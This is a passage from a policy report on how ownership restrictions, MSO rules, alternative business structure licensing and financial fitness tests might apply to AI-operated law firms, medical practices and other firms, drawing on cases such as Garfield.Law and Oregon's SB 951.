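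If, on the reasoning in *Halmer*, an investor can influence a law firm through the power to withdraw money, then the supplier of the model that does the firm's work can influence it through the power to withdraw the model. An ownership restriction does not cover that supplier. Lenders and large clients can make similar threats. A country that relies on *Halmer* to keep investors out of AI-operated law firms has good reason to regulate the supply contract as well.

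Both judgments also depend on the existence of a profession with its own conduct rules. There is no professional licence for running a gift shop, so a government would have to create one before it could reserve AI-managed gift shops for licensed people. The Court has also been less willing to accept ownership restrictions where the possible harm is smaller. In 2005 it rejected a Greek rule that required a qualified optician to hold at least half of any company owning an optician's shop, and in the Saarland case it distinguished medicines from spectacles because medicines can do more harm. A European government could therefore probably keep applying its existing bans to AI-operated pharmacies and law firms, but would struggle to defend a ban covering every AI-operated firm.

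### Whether quality falls when investors buy in

The Court allowed governments to act before a risk was proved, so neither case depended on how patients or clients had actually fared under outside owners. The best evidence on this question comes from American health care, where private-equity funds have bought many hospitals, nursing homes and practices. These funds buy companies with investors' money and, often, a lot of debt, and aim to sell them at a profit within several years.

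*Changes in Hospital Adverse Events and Patient Outcomes Associated With Private Equity Acquisition* (Kannan, Bruch and Song, 2023) compared 51 hospitals bought by private equity funds with 259 similar hospitals that were not. It used claims from Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people, from three years before each purchase to three years after. Comparing changes in the two groups removes the effects of fixed differences between hospitals and of trends that affected both groups. Complications such as falls and infections rose by 25% at the purchased hospitals relative to the others, or 4.6 more per 10,000 stays. Bloodstream infections from central lines, which are tubes placed in large veins, rose by 38%, even though the hospitals placed fewer lines.

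Deaths in hospital, by contrast, fell slightly at the purchased hospitals, and there was no difference 30 days after discharge. The purchased hospitals were treating somewhat younger patients and transferring more of them elsewhere, which may explain the fall. A follow-up, *Hospital Staffing and Patient Outcomes After Private Equity Acquisition* (Kannan and colleagues, 2025), found about seven more deaths per 10,000 emergency department visits after a purchase, an increase of roughly 13%. Staffing and pay fell over the same period. Hospitals that attract a private-equity buyer may still differ from the rest in ways the matching did not account for, and Medicare data leave out most younger patients.

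Selection is a harder problem with nursing homes, because private-equity homes tend to admit healthier patients, which makes them look better in a simple comparison. People usually choose a home near where they live, so in *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare*, Gupta, Howell and colleagues (2024) used the distance to the nearest private-equity home to predict who would enter one for reasons unrelated to health. They found that going to such a home raised the death rate among short-stay Medicare patients by about 11%, counting the stay and the following 90 days. Nurse staffing and compliance with care standards also fell. The estimate applies to patients whose choice depended on distance, and it would be wrong if distance were related to health in ways the researchers had not accounted for.

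Singh and colleagues (2022) studied the kind of firm that the medical ownership ban is meant to protect, comparing 578 dermatology, eye and digestive-disease practices that private-equity funds acquired with 2,874 that stayed independent. Insurers' payments per claim rose by 11% more at the acquired practices, and visits by new patients also increased. The researchers could not tell from the data whether those patients needed the extra care. A 2023 *BMJ* review of 55 studies of private equity in health care found that costs usually rose and that the effects on quality were mixed to harmful.

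These studies are good evidence that the type of owner can affect patients, but weaker evidence for reserving ownership to professionals. Most of the comparison hospitals and nursing homes did not belong to doctors or nurses either, so the studies compare private equity with other institutional owners, including charities and ordinary companies. A law that barred only short-term, heavily indebted buyers might prevent much of the same harm. The hospital results also don't settle whether law firms need such a restriction. The Association of Professional Responsibility Lawyers' *Report Regarding Proposed Revisions to ABA Model Rule 5.4* (2024) argues that lawyers can remain independent when nonlawyers are involved.

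The findings do not apply directly to AI-operated firms, because staff cuts are a likely cause of the harm in the nursing homes and emergency departments, and an AI-operated firm has few staff to cut. Its owner could still save money by switching to a cheaper model, testing less or dismissing the people who check difficult cases. Patients would notice these cuts no more easily than a shortage of nurses. But nobody has yet measured whether investors make such cuts more often than professionals do.

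### The usual way round the ban

Investors bought those 578 practices in a country where most states forbid them to own one. They usually do it with a management services organisation (MSO), a company that investors may own and that runs the business side of a practice. Lawyers often call the practice a "friendly PC", meaning a professional corporation whose owner is friendly to the MSO. Oregon's legislature and Bass, Berry & Sims' *Oregon Enacts SB 951 Targeting MSO Influence and Healthcare Practitioner Noncompetes* both describe ways in which contracts can tie the two together. A typical arrangement goes like this:

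1. Investors set up the MSO as an ordinary company, which needs no medical licence.
2. A licensed doctor, often one who already works for the MSO, owns all the shares of a separate medical practice.
3. The practice employs the clinicians and signs a long contract with the MSO, which supplies other staff, premises, billing and software for a fee.
4. The doctor signs a second contract, sometimes called a continuity agreement, that restricts any sale of the shares and lets the MSO choose a new owner if certain events occur.

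The MSO's fee moves profit from the practice to the investors. Suppose a practice collects $10 million a year and pays its clinicians $5 million. The MSO charges $4.8 million for services that cost it $3.8 million, so it makes $1 million. The doctor who owns the practice is left with $200,000. The investors receive five-sixths of the combined profit without owning any shares in the practice. The continuity agreement protects this arrangement, because a doctor who tries to renegotiate the fee can be removed from the practice soon afterwards.

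Some doctors who own practices on these terms are real partners in the business, while others are close to being nominees. Olgin (2026), in *Oregon ER doctors win a 'David and Goliath' battle*, quotes the health-law professor Erin Fuse Brown, who says the physician owners are often not involved in care and hand hiring and firing over to the company. Defenders of MSOs reply that doctors have little training in billing or property, and that many practices need outside investment to survive.

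Accountants use a similar structure. An investor buys a firm's tax and consulting business, while licensed accountants keep a separate company that signs the audits and pays the other business for staff and services. Grant Thornton's American firm adopted this structure in 2024, when a group led by the private-equity firm New Mountain Capital invested in it. For law firms, Model Rule 5.4 adds an obstacle, because a management fee set as a percentage of legal fees looks very much like fee sharing. An MSO serving a law firm would be safer charging a flat price or its costs plus a margin.

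### An AI supplier in the MSO's place

A management services organization (MSO) can influence treatment only through the doctors. It can shorten appointments or hire doctors who do as they are told, but a doctor still sees the patient. An AI supplier that replaced the MSO could provide the consultation itself.

Suppose the practice in the example moves online. Its software takes each patient's history, suggests a diagnosis, drafts the prescription and codes the bill, while a small team of doctors signs the results. Clinicians' pay falls from $5 million to $500,000. The owner still keeps $200,000, and the outside supplier charges the remaining $9.3 million, which raises its share of revenue from 48% to 93%. The share register still lists one licensed doctor as the sole owner.

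The supplier could control the practice without most of the MSO's contracts. It could set the software's threshold for referring patients to specialists, and so decide how much specialist care they receive, without giving any doctor an order. It might not need a continuity agreement either, because software licences often let the supplier end the contract if the customer changes hands. If the practice cannot operate without the software, that clause gives the supplier a veto over the next owner.

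As in any firm that rents its model, the doctor's bargaining power with the supplier depends on how easily the practice could switch to another. The practice exists mainly to hold a licence if the supplier owns the records and the brand, recruited the doctor, and could replace the doctor more easily than the doctor could replace the software.

### Oregon's and California's laws of 2025

Olgin reports that Oregon, California and Vermont have passed laws against corporate control of medical practices. The Oregon and California laws are closer to what a rule for AI-operated firms would need than a law that only requires a doctor to own the shares, though neither state drafted its law with AI suppliers in mind.

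Oregon's Senate Bill 951 applies to any management services organization (MSO), a company that provides management services to a medical practice for payment under a written agreement. The Oregon Legislative Assembly's *House Bill 3410* (2025) restates and amends the law. Its text bars an MSO and its insiders from owning most of a practice that the MSO manages, voting the practice's shares or, with listed exceptions, restricting their sale. It also bars "de facto control" that affects clinical decisions or the quality of care. An MSO has this control if it makes the final decision on matters including clinicians' hiring and pay, the length of appointments, clinical standards, diagnostic coding and prices. It may still give advice and support on business matters.

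A contract term that breaks these rules is void. A clinician or practice that loses money can sue for damages, and the court may add punitive damages and legal fees. The law took effect in January 2026 for MSO structures created after 9 June 2025, and existing ones have until January 2029 to comply, according to McDermott Will & Schulte's *Oregon Enacts Expansive Corporate Practice of Medicine Bill* (2025).

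An AI supplier that handled billing or scheduling for an Oregon practice would seem to be an MSO under this definition. If it set the software's referral threshold without the practice's agreement, it would probably be setting a clinical standard. A supplier of diagnosis alone is harder to classify, because the definition excludes services that amount to practising medicine. Oregon would then have to rely on its older ban on unlicensed practice. The law also exempts telemedicine businesses with no clinic in the state from the limits on majority ownership and on voting the practice's shares. This exemption would cover many AI-operated practices. The ban on de facto control would still apply to them and would be their most important restriction under the law.

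The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 351* (2025) has a narrower target, covering private-equity groups and hedge funds involved "in any manner" with a medical or dental practice. They may not interfere with decisions about tests, referrals, treatment or how many patients a doctor sees. They also may not control patient records, billing codes, the terms of contracts with insurers, or the choice of equipment. Companies they control may not sign contracts that would give them these powers. The state's Attorney General can ask a court to stop violations and can recover legal costs.

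Whether the law applies therefore depends on who owns the supplier. It restricts the contracts that an AI company may sign with a practice if a private-equity fund controls the company, but it probably does not apply if a large technology firm owns the company, even if the software and the contract are identical. An outside company may also help with records, coding and equipment as long as the doctor keeps "ultimate responsibility for, or approval of" the decisions. A doctor who approves everything the software proposes might satisfy that condition. Oregon's focus on who actually has the final say suits AI better, though a court would need evidence from inside the firm to apply it.

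### Enforcement in 2026

The first major test in Oregon involved emergency doctors in Eugene. In February 2026 the hospital network PeaceHealth announced that it would replace Eugene Emergency Physicians, a local group that had staffed its emergency departments for 35 years, with ApolloMD, a management company from Georgia. ApolloMD was setting up a new practice, Lane Emergency Physicians, with a doctor as its owner. The local group sued under SB 951 and asked a federal judge, Mustafa Kasubhai, to block the change.

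Over nearly 30 hours of hearings, the judge pressed witnesses on whether the new practice was independent. ApolloMD's chief executive and the doctor who owned the practice often said they did not know the details of its ownership and operations. Documents showed that the doctor had worked for ApolloMD since 2023. The judge called the arrangement a "shell game" and said he believed both men had lied under oath, according to Lookout Eugene-Springfield's *PeaceHealth ER case shows that Oregon's new medical law has teeth* (2026). ApolloMD's chief executive has said the company does not interfere in how its doctors practise.

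On 6 May the hospital agreed to keep the local group, before the judge had ruled on the request. The result shows that the law can stop a deal, but it does not settle what counts as de facto control. Conditions were also unusually favourable, because the local group had 41 clinicians and a contract to lose, and none of the 41 would agree to work under ApolloMD for at least 90 days. An AI-operated practice may employ no group of doctors with the same knowledge or reason to sue.

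In California, most of the pressure has come from Attorney General Rob Bonta. In May 2026 his office reached a $2 million settlement with Aspen Dental over alleged corporate control of dental practices, according to Becker's ASC's *Inside this state's crackdown on physician practice control*. In June it announced a settlement with the clinic company Carbon Health and its co-founder that also covered advertising and billing. PublicCEO's *Carbon Health Settlement Adds to California's Growing Scrutiny of MSO-Friendly PC Arrangements* (2026) reports that the defendants admitted no wrongdoing and that the deal still needed a court's approval. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) reads the Carbon Health settlement as a warning against overt control of practices, but notes that it does not make every friendly PC illegal.

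Bonta also filed an amicus brief in *Art Center Holdings*, a dispute about a continuity agreement that a private-equity-backed MSO had used to replace the doctor who owned a practice. The trial court found that the replacement raised a problem under the corporate-practice ban because the reason for it appeared to be clinical, according to *California Attorney General Files Amicus Brief Scrutinizing Continuity Agreements* (Watkins, Saran and Franco, 2026). Bonta urged the appeal court to read the ban more strictly. If it does, other contracts that let a company choose a practice's owner would be at risk, and a software licence with much the same effect could be challenged next.

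### Why a human licence-holder need not mean human work

Several states have made clear that AI cannot hold a professional licence. The Delaware General Assembly's *House Bill No. 191* (2026), which the governor signed on 23 April, bars any "nonhuman entity", including an AI agent, from holding a licence as a nurse or physician assistant or a certificate to practise medicine. It also bars these entities from using titles such as doctor, physician and registered nurse. Existing penalties for misusing medical titles apply, according to Orrick's *U.S. AI Law Tracker*.

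The American College of Radiology summarises related laws that other states have passed. Oregon bars nonhuman entities from using certain nursing titles. In Washington, only a "human person" may practise as a nurse. California can act against developers and users of AI systems that imply the system holds a health-care licence, or that a licensed person provided the work.

Delaware's law protects patients from a false impression and blocks one route to AI ownership. If only licensed doctors may own a practice and no AI can become one, an AI cannot qualify as an owner, however capable it is. The law does not limit what software does under a human's licence. The Cape Gazette's *Healthcare AI bill passes unanimously in the House* (2026) reports that the sponsor, Cindy Romer, said it "does not ban AI in healthcare" and that patients should know who provides their care and who is accountable.

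A professional licence permits someone to do the work and makes them answerable for it, but it does not normally require them to do any particular part of it themselves. Doctors have long relied on assistants and machines, and lawyers sign documents that juniors drafted. The number of people a supervisor could oversee used to limit this delegation, and software removes that limit. A doctor who signs 400 AI consultations in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each. Every patient still has a licensed human doctor on the record, and the practice satisfies an ownership restriction if that doctor holds the shares.

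Drafters who want the licence-holder to do more than sign must write that duty into the rules. They could start from German pharmacy law, which requires owners to manage their main pharmacy personally and limits each owner to four pharmacies in neighbouring districts so that the owner can supervise them. Distance matters little for an online firm, but a limit on volume could serve the same purpose. For example, a regulator might allow one owner to be responsible for 20,000 AI consultations a year and require the owner to reread a random 2% of them, or 400 files, which would take 100 hours at 15 minutes each.

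A fixed limit would also remove much of AI's cost advantage. A service that could treat two million people a year would need 100 owners instead of one, and their pay would add to the price. The regulator could raise the limit for firms whose software makes few serious errors in independent tests. The rule would then rely less on the owner's licence and more on the quality of the tests.

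## Licensing firms with outside owners

A government can let outsiders invest and license the firm itself, rather than reserve ownership for professionals. England and Wales did this for law firms through the Legal Services Act 2007. Arizona followed in 2020, when its Supreme Court repealed the state's version of Model Rule 5.4. A law firm licensed this way is called an alternative business structure (ABS). The regulator examines the larger owners, and the firm must appoint someone responsible for its compliance. One English ABS, Garfield.Law, already does most of its legal work with AI, so these licences give some idea of how a regulator might admit an AI-operated firm.

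### The licence in England and Wales

The firm applies for the licence, usually to the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA). Under the Act, an owner who is not a lawyer needs the regulator's approval to hold 10% or more of the firm's shares or votes, or a smaller stake that brings significant influence over its management. Stakes in a parent company also count. The regulator considers whether the investor is fit and proper, much as a bank regulator would, and whether the investment would make the firm less likely to meet its professional duties.

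At least one manager must be a lawyer, and the regulator must approve the firm's two compliance officers. One, the head of legal practice, must also be a lawyer, and must take all reasonable steps to keep the firm within the terms of its licence and report failures to the regulator. The other, the head of finance and administration, has similar duties under the accounting rules, which mainly protect clients' money. Nonlawyer owners, managers and employees must not cause or substantially contribute to a breach of professional rules by the firm or its lawyers.

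If a firm breaks the terms of its licence, the regulator can fine it up to £250 million, or suspend or revoke the licence. It can also disqualify individuals from managing or working in an ABS and ask the High Court to order an unapproved investor to sell their shares.

### The licence in Arizona

Arizona's Committee on Alternative Business Structures reviews each application and makes a recommendation to the state Supreme Court, which decides. According to Holland & Knight (2025), forms are required from the firm, its compliance lawyer, its "designated principal" (who deals with the regulator's staff) and every "authorized person". Authorized persons include anyone with the legal right to make decisions for the firm and anyone with a large enough stake in it.

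The Arizona Supreme Court's *Administrative Order No. 2025-227* (2025) raised the ownership stake that triggers an examination from 10% to 25% and now counts only direct interests. If four funds each owned 24% of a law firm and a lawyer owned the other 4%, Arizona would have examined all four funds under the old rule. Their stakes would no longer trigger an examination, although together they own 96% of the firm. In England, all four would need approval.

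The order defines an economic interest to include shares and also a right to payment for management services or for the use of property, including software, if the payment depends on the firm's revenue or profits. An AI supplier that charged a law firm 30% of the firm's revenue would therefore be an authorized person, and Arizona would examine it as it examines a large investor. A supplier that charged a flat $3 million to a firm with $10 million in revenue would earn the same amount without being examined, unless the contract also let it make decisions for the firm. Many AI developers charge by usage, which the definition probably does not cover either.

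The compliance lawyer must have decision-making authority in the firm and must not have been disbarred in the past ten years. They may be an independent contractor and may serve up to three ABSs. Twice a year they audit the firm's policies and write a report, which they must keep but need not send to the court. The firm must also have an active Arizona lawyer at all times. The programme's manager confirmed, in reply to a question about the draft, that the compliance lawyer can be that person (Brazil, 2025, *7-209 Alternative Business Structures*). A firm that automated everything else might therefore need only one lawyer, who could also work for two other firms.

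| | England and Wales | Arizona |
|---|---|---|
| Who grants the licence | The regulator, usually the SRA | The state Supreme Court, after a committee's recommendation |
| Outside owners examined | Those with 10% or more, directly or through a parent company, or with significant influence | Those with 25% or more, held directly, or with a legal right to make decisions |
| Compliance officers | Head of legal practice, and head of finance and administration | Compliance lawyer |
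| Professional insurance | Compulsory | Optional, but the firm must disclose whether it has any |

Arizona has extended the term of its licences to two years, according to the Committee on Alternative Business Structures' *ABS Committee Annual Report to Supreme Court for 2024* (2025). The committee can refuse to renew a licence if the firm no longer meets the requirements, and discipline can go as far as revocation. The Arizona Supreme Court also attaches conditions to individual licences. Its *Administrative Order No. 2026-99* (2026), which approved Casium Legal in July 2026, required the firm to operate consistently with its application.

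### Utah's sandbox

Utah chose a regulatory sandbox, in which selected firms operate under relaxed rules while the regulator collects data on them. Since 2020, firms in the sandbox have been able to obtain a waiver of the ban on nonlawyer owners, the ban on practising law without a licence, or both. Stanford Law School's *Regulatory Innovation at the Crossroads*, by David Freeman Engstrom, Natalie Knowlton and Lucy Ricca, describes the sandbox.

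Utah's second waiver, which lets nonlawyers or software serve clients, is probably more useful to an AI-operated firm than the first, which lets the firm take outside investment. A Utah firm can hold both. An Arizona ABS may raise money from anyone, but only people authorised to practise law may give its clients legal advice, and software is not authorised.

Few firms use this freedom. The number of firms in the sandbox fell from 39 in 2022 to 11 in April 2025 because regulators narrowed the eligibility criteria. They were worried partly about firms that specialised in personal injury and mass torts (large groups of similar injury claims), and they strictly limited the types of clients that firms could serve. The Stanford researchers add that the sandbox has not attracted the kinds of technology regulators may have hoped for. The sandbox is due to expire in 2027, so a company that built a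 service around the waivers could not count on keeping them. Delaware has since proposed a sandbox of its own, for AI-managed companies.

### Garfield.Law

Philip Young, a former commercial litigator, and Daniel Long, a quantum physicist, founded Garfield.Law to recover business debts of up to £10,000 through the small claims court. The firm has angel investors. Endole's *Garfield.Law Limited*, a profile with company data from January 2026, shows nine shareholders, with Young as the only registered controller.

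The SRA's *Register of licensed bodies (ABS)* lists Young as both head of legal practice and head of finance and administration. He controls the firm and must also report its failures to the regulator. English rules allow one person to hold all three roles, and a very small firm can hardly avoid it, but the compliance officers then cannot act as a check on the controller.

A customer uploads an unpaid invoice, and the software checks whether the claim is too old and the debtor appears solvent. According to Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm*, the software can then send a "polite chaser" for £2 or a formal letter before action for £7.50, answer the debtor's reply, issue a claim and prepare the papers for trial. The SRA spent eight months reviewing the firm. According to the SRA's announcement, the system cannot propose case law, because language models often invent cases,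 and it takes a step only after the client approves it.

Client approval is a weak check on legal quality. A plumber can confirm that an invoice is genuine and that the letter gives the right amount, but may not know whether the claim is legally sound. The SRA relies on lawyers for that, and holds named solicitors responsible for everything the system produces. When the firm launched, Young was personally checking every output, the Law Gazette reported, and he planned to check only a sample, chosen by risk, once he was confident in the results.

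Garfield won its first trial about a year later. Tamires Camal Taquidir, a freelance HR consultant, used it to pursue £7,000 in unpaid fees. The software produced the particulars of claim, four witness statements and the trial bundle, and a human barrister, Dominic Li, argued the case for three hours. The judge awarded the full sum and dismissed a counterclaim, according to Legal Futures' *First court case win for AI-powered law firm*. The judge did not comment on the AI-written papers, which Young took as a compliment. This is only slight evidence of their quality, because judges do not normally comment on the quality of a party's paperwork and the court has not published the judgment.

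The firm says customers have started more than 600 claims and that it has recovered or resolved more than £500,000. That is about £830 per claim started, although "resolved" may include claims that ended without payment. The figures do not show how many claims failed or how many documents Young had to correct. Customers have started roughly eleven claims a week, which one lawyer could probably still check in full. A firm with a hundred times as many claims would have to check only a sample, and Garfield's results so far provide little evidence about how well that would work.

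### LawFairy

LawFairy, the English firm that checks whether people qualify for visas, received its authorisation in early 2026. Its founder, Raj Panasar, prefers not to call the system AI, but he described it as "deterministic (or symbolic) AI" in Artificial Lawyer's *LawFairy ‘Technology-Only Law Firm’ Gets Regulatory Approval* (2026). He has also written that language models operate within its rules and do not determine the outcomes.

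Lawyers validated LawFairy's rules in advance but do not approve each report. Panasar told Legal Futures that the system did not need ongoing supervision because immigration lawyers and others had tested it thousands of times. This is reasonable for a system that always gives the same answer to the same facts, if the rules are right and the customer enters the facts correctly. It would be much harder to defend for a language model, which can answer a question correctly in testing and then get a reworded version wrong. LawFairy advises users who seem vulnerable to consult a lawyer earlier in the process. It has not reported how many of its eligibility reports proved correct.

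According to Global Legal Post's *SRA authorises new AI-powered law firm LawFairy*, the regulated firm, LawFairy Services, is separate from LawFairy Ltd, which develops and licenses the software and which the SRA does not regulate. Panasar is the sole director and registered controller of LawFairy Ltd. Endole's *Lawfairy Limited* lists one shareholder in January 2026, although the company had issued new shares in October. It also shows that in March 2025 the company owed about £339,000 and had assets of £55,000.

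For now this division may not matter much, because Panasar runs the technology company and also answers publicly for the law firm. But if he sold LawFairy Ltd, the buyer would control the rules that produce every report without owning any of the law firm. The SRA could still impose conditions on LawFairy Services, such as a duty to test each update. Its power to examine the buyer would depend on whether the software contract counted as significant influence, and the English ownership test is mainly about shares and votes.

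### Eudia Counsel

Eudia, an AI company in Palo Alto, set up Eudia Counsel to do contract work and review documents for mergers. The Arizona Supreme Court approved the firm in June 2025, according to a news report that Eudia republished. Other companies, including LegalZoom and the accounting firm KPMG, have opened law firms under Arizona's rules.

Eudia Counsel is less automated than the two English firms. It uses Eudia's AI alongside human lawyers (Eudia, 2025), and Arizona's practice rules would make it difficult to operate without the lawyers. Its compliance lawyer answers to the regulator for the firm, while its lawyers remain responsible for their own advice. Eudia has not published error rates or client outcomes for the firm. The risk to clients is probably lower than at Garfield, because Eudia Counsel's customers are mostly companies with legal departments, which can judge a contract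 review better than most of Garfield's customers can judge a court filing.

### Formal complaints and aggrieved clients

The three AI firms are too new to show whether clients fare worse when outsiders own the firm, but there is more evidence from the wider programmes in Arizona and Utah. In *Legal Innovation After Reform*, Engstrom, Knowlton and Ricca (2025) examined five years of data from both states and concluded that harm to consumers remained minimal. Over the same period, Arizona's programme grew from 19 ABSs in 2022 to 136 in April 2025.

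Utah had received 20 complaints about sandbox firms by April 2025, and the study put the rate of harm at about one case per 5,869 services. In Arizona, two ABSs had faced formal discipline, both over procedure and oversight. Utah's figures depend partly on the firms, which must report complaints as a condition of taking part. Above the Law's *Legal Reforms In Utah & Arizona Made Law Better* (2022) gives an earlier count of eleven complaints up to June 2022. Utah's regulator judged that six concerned possible harm from the legal service and that the rest were about matters such as a provider's tone. It considered all eleven resolved.

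In early 2026 the *Arizona Republic* published a very different account by Laura Gersony, who interviewed clients, read court records and looked at how individual firms operated. According to LawNext, she found that clients, prosecutors or others had accused more than a dozen licensees of harming clients or breaking consumer protection laws. The *Washington Times* (2026) puts the share at 10% of licensees. A woman in Texas said one firm had flooded her phone with illegal automated calls, and she later settled with it. A federal judge in California said another firm was after a "quick buck" when it used misleading terms to draw authors away from a class-action settlement. Prosecutors in Alabama were investigating one firm's connection to what they called a deceptive scheme aimed at car accident victims.

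Both accounts can be accurate. Suppose a firm misleads 50 of its 1,000 clients, ten of them realise it, three complain to the regulator, and none of the complaints leads to a published order. A researcher who reads only the published orders would miss the harm that a reporter could find by talking to the ten. Arizona's figures are especially likely to miss people in other states, where at least half of its licensees do business. A client in Alabama may complain to a local prosecutor, or may not know that an Arizona court licensed the firm. The woman in Texas complained about phone calls, which a study of legal services might not count.

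But interviews cannot show how common harm is. Gersony's cases include accusations that no court has ruled on, and ordinary personal injury firms attract accusations too. When LawNext asked Knowlton about the investigation, she said regulators and researchers should take the allegations seriously, but that she had yet to see any data on whether ABSs harm clients at a higher rate than other law firms do. She also explained that the Stanford study had used application papers and public information from regulators, which in Arizona meant published disciplinary orders.

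Existing data do not allow that comparison. *Alternative Business Structures in the U.S*, by IAALS, a legal reform institute at the University of Denver, reports 24 charges in Arizona's ABS programme, four of which led to formal complaints against firms or their compliance lawyers. Arizona's whole legal profession had 25,820 active lawyers and 2,797 charges in 2023, or about 11 charges per 100 lawyers. The first figure counts charges in a programme that licenses firms, which might have two lawyers or two hundred, while the second is a rate per lawyer. IAALS nevertheless concludes that ABSs have not increased consumer harm, which these figures cannot establish. A fair comparison would require asking a random sample of clients from both kinds of firm about the same type of case.

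England should offer better evidence, because the same regulator and ombudsman deal with ABSs and with most traditional law firms. English regulators have published clearer findings on innovation than on harm. In 2015 the Enterprise Research Centre surveyed legal businesses for the SRA and the Legal Services Board, which oversees the legal regulators. It found that solicitors' firms with ABS status were 13 to 15% more likely than otherwise similar firms to introduce new legal services. This supports the economic argument for outside investment, although new services are not necessarily good ones. Raw complaint counts would also be hard to interpret in England, because many ABSs handle large numbers of injury claims for individuals, who complain more often than corporate clients do.

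The *Republic* also questioned the independence of Arizona's oversight, reporting that several members of the committee that reviews applications earn money by advising applicants. One committee member, Taylor Bell, founded a company called Arizona ABS Law. Bell told ComplexDiscovery that the system was "way more protective than any other law firm" because compliance lawyers risk their own licences. Arizona's Chief Justice, Ann Timmer, told the *Republic* that the court lacked the capacity to monitor firms all the time. If so, oversight depends heavily on a compliance lawyer whom the firm pays and whose audit reports usually stay in the firm's files.

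### Arizona's new limits and other states' responses

Arizona restricted the programme in March 2026. Brazil (2026), in *ACJA 7-209*, had published a draft of the change in January, before the *Republic*'s series appeared. The Arizona Supreme Court's *Administrative Order No. 2026-31* (2026) requires a licence to further, "at least in part", the programme's aims for people in Arizona. The committee must also make sure that lawyers in an ABS provide legal services to clients, at least in part. The second condition targets firms that work mainly as call centres, advertising for clients and then passing them to lawyers in other states for a share of the fee.

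The Arizona Supreme Court has treated the "at least in part" condition as a real requirement, even though the wording could mean very little. A firm with 1,000 clients might claim to comply by serving ten people in Phoenix. In July 2026 the court's *Administrative Order No. 2026-98* (2026) refused a licence to DMX Partners, although a divided committee had recommended approval. The court found that the company had not shown a sufficient connection to Arizona or a clear plan to improve access to legal services there.

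Other states have mostly responded by restricting their own lawyers. According to The Washington Times, California has since January 2026 banned its lawyers from sharing fees with firms owned by nonlawyers, and a 2025 ethics opinion in Texas said that lawyers may not practise with such firms. Florida and Maryland have also imposed restrictions, and bills against ABSs were advancing in Colorado and Illinois in April. *Tennessee decides against non-lawyer investors owning firms* (O'Brien, 2026) reported in October that the state had considered letting nonlawyers own shares in law firms and decided against it. Washington State, by contrast, has approved a pilot programme.

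A fee-sharing ban works because an Arizona firm that wants to run a case in California usually needs a California lawyer, who could lose their licence for sharing fees with the firm. The ban would work less well against an AI-operated firm. If software in Arizona drafted a contract for a customer in San Diego, there might be no California lawyer involved. California would then have to treat the service as unauthorised practice of law and pursue a company in another state.

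### Which parts of the licence would carry over

The examination of owners could apply to AI-operated firms with few changes, because an investor's honesty and finances matter whether people or software do the work. The English threshold would suit these firms better than Arizona's because it covers smaller stakes and stakes held through a parent company. A drafter could add Arizona's clause on payments for software and extend it to flat and usage-based fees, so that a supplier could not avoid examination by changing its pricing formula. The clause would need an exception for suppliers of standard products.

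Compulsory insurance would carry over too, and it matters more for a firm with few assets. Garfield.Law's assets exceeded its debts by about £85,000 in May 2024, before it was licensed, so insurance would have to pay for any serious mistake that affected many clients. An insurer also has its own reasons to examine the software. Panasar said that LawFairy's insurers, like the SRA, were reassured once they understood that its decisions followed fixed rules and that an auditor could trace them. A firm that uses a language model would have to offer other evidence, such as test results.

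Arizona requires a firm to operate as its application described. This could be one of the most useful licence conditions, because a regulator can check it against records of the software, but it would need more detail. An ABS must tell Arizona within 30 days about a new compliance lawyer or authorized person, but the rule does not mention a new model. A firm could win approval with a model that its lawyers had tested for a year and replace it the following week. The licence could list the changes that need notice or new tests, such as using a different model or letting the software act without the client's approval.

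The compliance officer's role depends much more on the profession. A head of legal practice knows the rules, has authority over the lawyers and could lose their career for ignoring misconduct. The manager of an AI-run gift shop has no professional licence to lose, so the law would have to create a personal penalty. In any trade, the officer of an AI-operated firm would also need the power to stop the software and the skill to test it. Arizona's audits cover policies and procedures, which can be sound even when the software gives bad advice, so an audit of an AI-operated firm should also include a random sample of its work.

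The rules on professional independence would carry over only in part. Arizona's committee checks that lawyers can act independently and in their clients' best interests, but this does little to protect clients of a firm where lawyers make almost none of the decisions. The English duty on nonlawyers is broader because it also covers breaches by the firm itself. An investor who ordered Garfield's software changed to pursue hopeless claims to earn fees might therefore violate it even if no solicitor had worked on those claims. Other countries could copy this wording and add that owners may not change the software in ways that put their own interests ahead of clients'.

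An ownership licence also does not determine whether software may do the work. England reserves certain activities, such as conducting litigation, and regulates immigration advice separately, but anyone may give most other legal advice. A company that sold AI advice on employment contracts might therefore not need an ABS licence, in which case its owners would not be examined. Most American states restrict legal advice much more broadly. If one of them copied Arizona's licence but kept its own practice rules, it would mostly get firms like Eudia Counsel, where lawyers work alongside the software, and some where a single lawyer takes responsibility for more work than anyone could read.

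## Testing whether owners and managers are fit

Bank and insurance regulators run the most developed fitness tests. They examine anyone who wants to buy a large stake in a firm, re-examine the buyer as the stake grows, and separately approve the people who will run the firm. These tests already cover AI-operated banks and insurers, but the legal criteria concern people and money and do not mention software. Regulators therefore have to work out how the criteria apply to a firm where people make few of the decisions.

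### Approval to buy a stake

In the UK, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) decides who may buy into banks and insurers, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) decides for most other financial firms. The rules are in *Part XII Control Over Authorised Persons* of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000. Anyone who decides to acquire 10% or more of the shares or votes in a regulated firm, or in its parent company, must notify the regulator and wait for approval. The buyer needs approval again to reach 20%, 30% and 50%. A stake below 10% also counts if it gives the holder significant influence over the firm's management. People who act together must add up their stakes.

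The regulator has 60 working days from the day it acknowledges a complete notice to decide whether to approve the purchase. It may pause this period once while the buyer answers questions, for up to 20 working days, or 30 if the buyer is based abroad. If the regulator has not responded by the deadline, the purchase counts as approved. Approval lasts a year unless the regulator sets a different period.

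The regulator may object only if the buyer's information is incomplete or if it has reasonable grounds under one of these criteria:

- the buyer's reputation
- the reputation, knowledge, skills and experience of anyone who will direct the firm as a result of the purchase
- the buyer's financial soundness
- the firm's ability to keep meeting its capital and other prudential requirements
- whether regulators could still supervise the firm effectively as part of the buyer's group
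- grounds to suspect money laundering or terrorist financing, or a greater risk of either

It must disregard the economic needs of the market, so it cannot turn a buyer away because the country already has enough insurers.

European Union law has the same basic design, because Britain adopted these rules while it was a member. The thresholds are normally 10%, 20%, 30% and 50%, the time limit is 60 working days, and the criteria are very similar. The European Central Bank decides on purchases of banks in the euro area, while national authorities decide on insurers. The FCA's *Prudential assessment of acquisitions and increases in control* says that Britain has since replaced the EU's detailed guidelines with its own. The new guidelines apply from November 2024, according to the same document.

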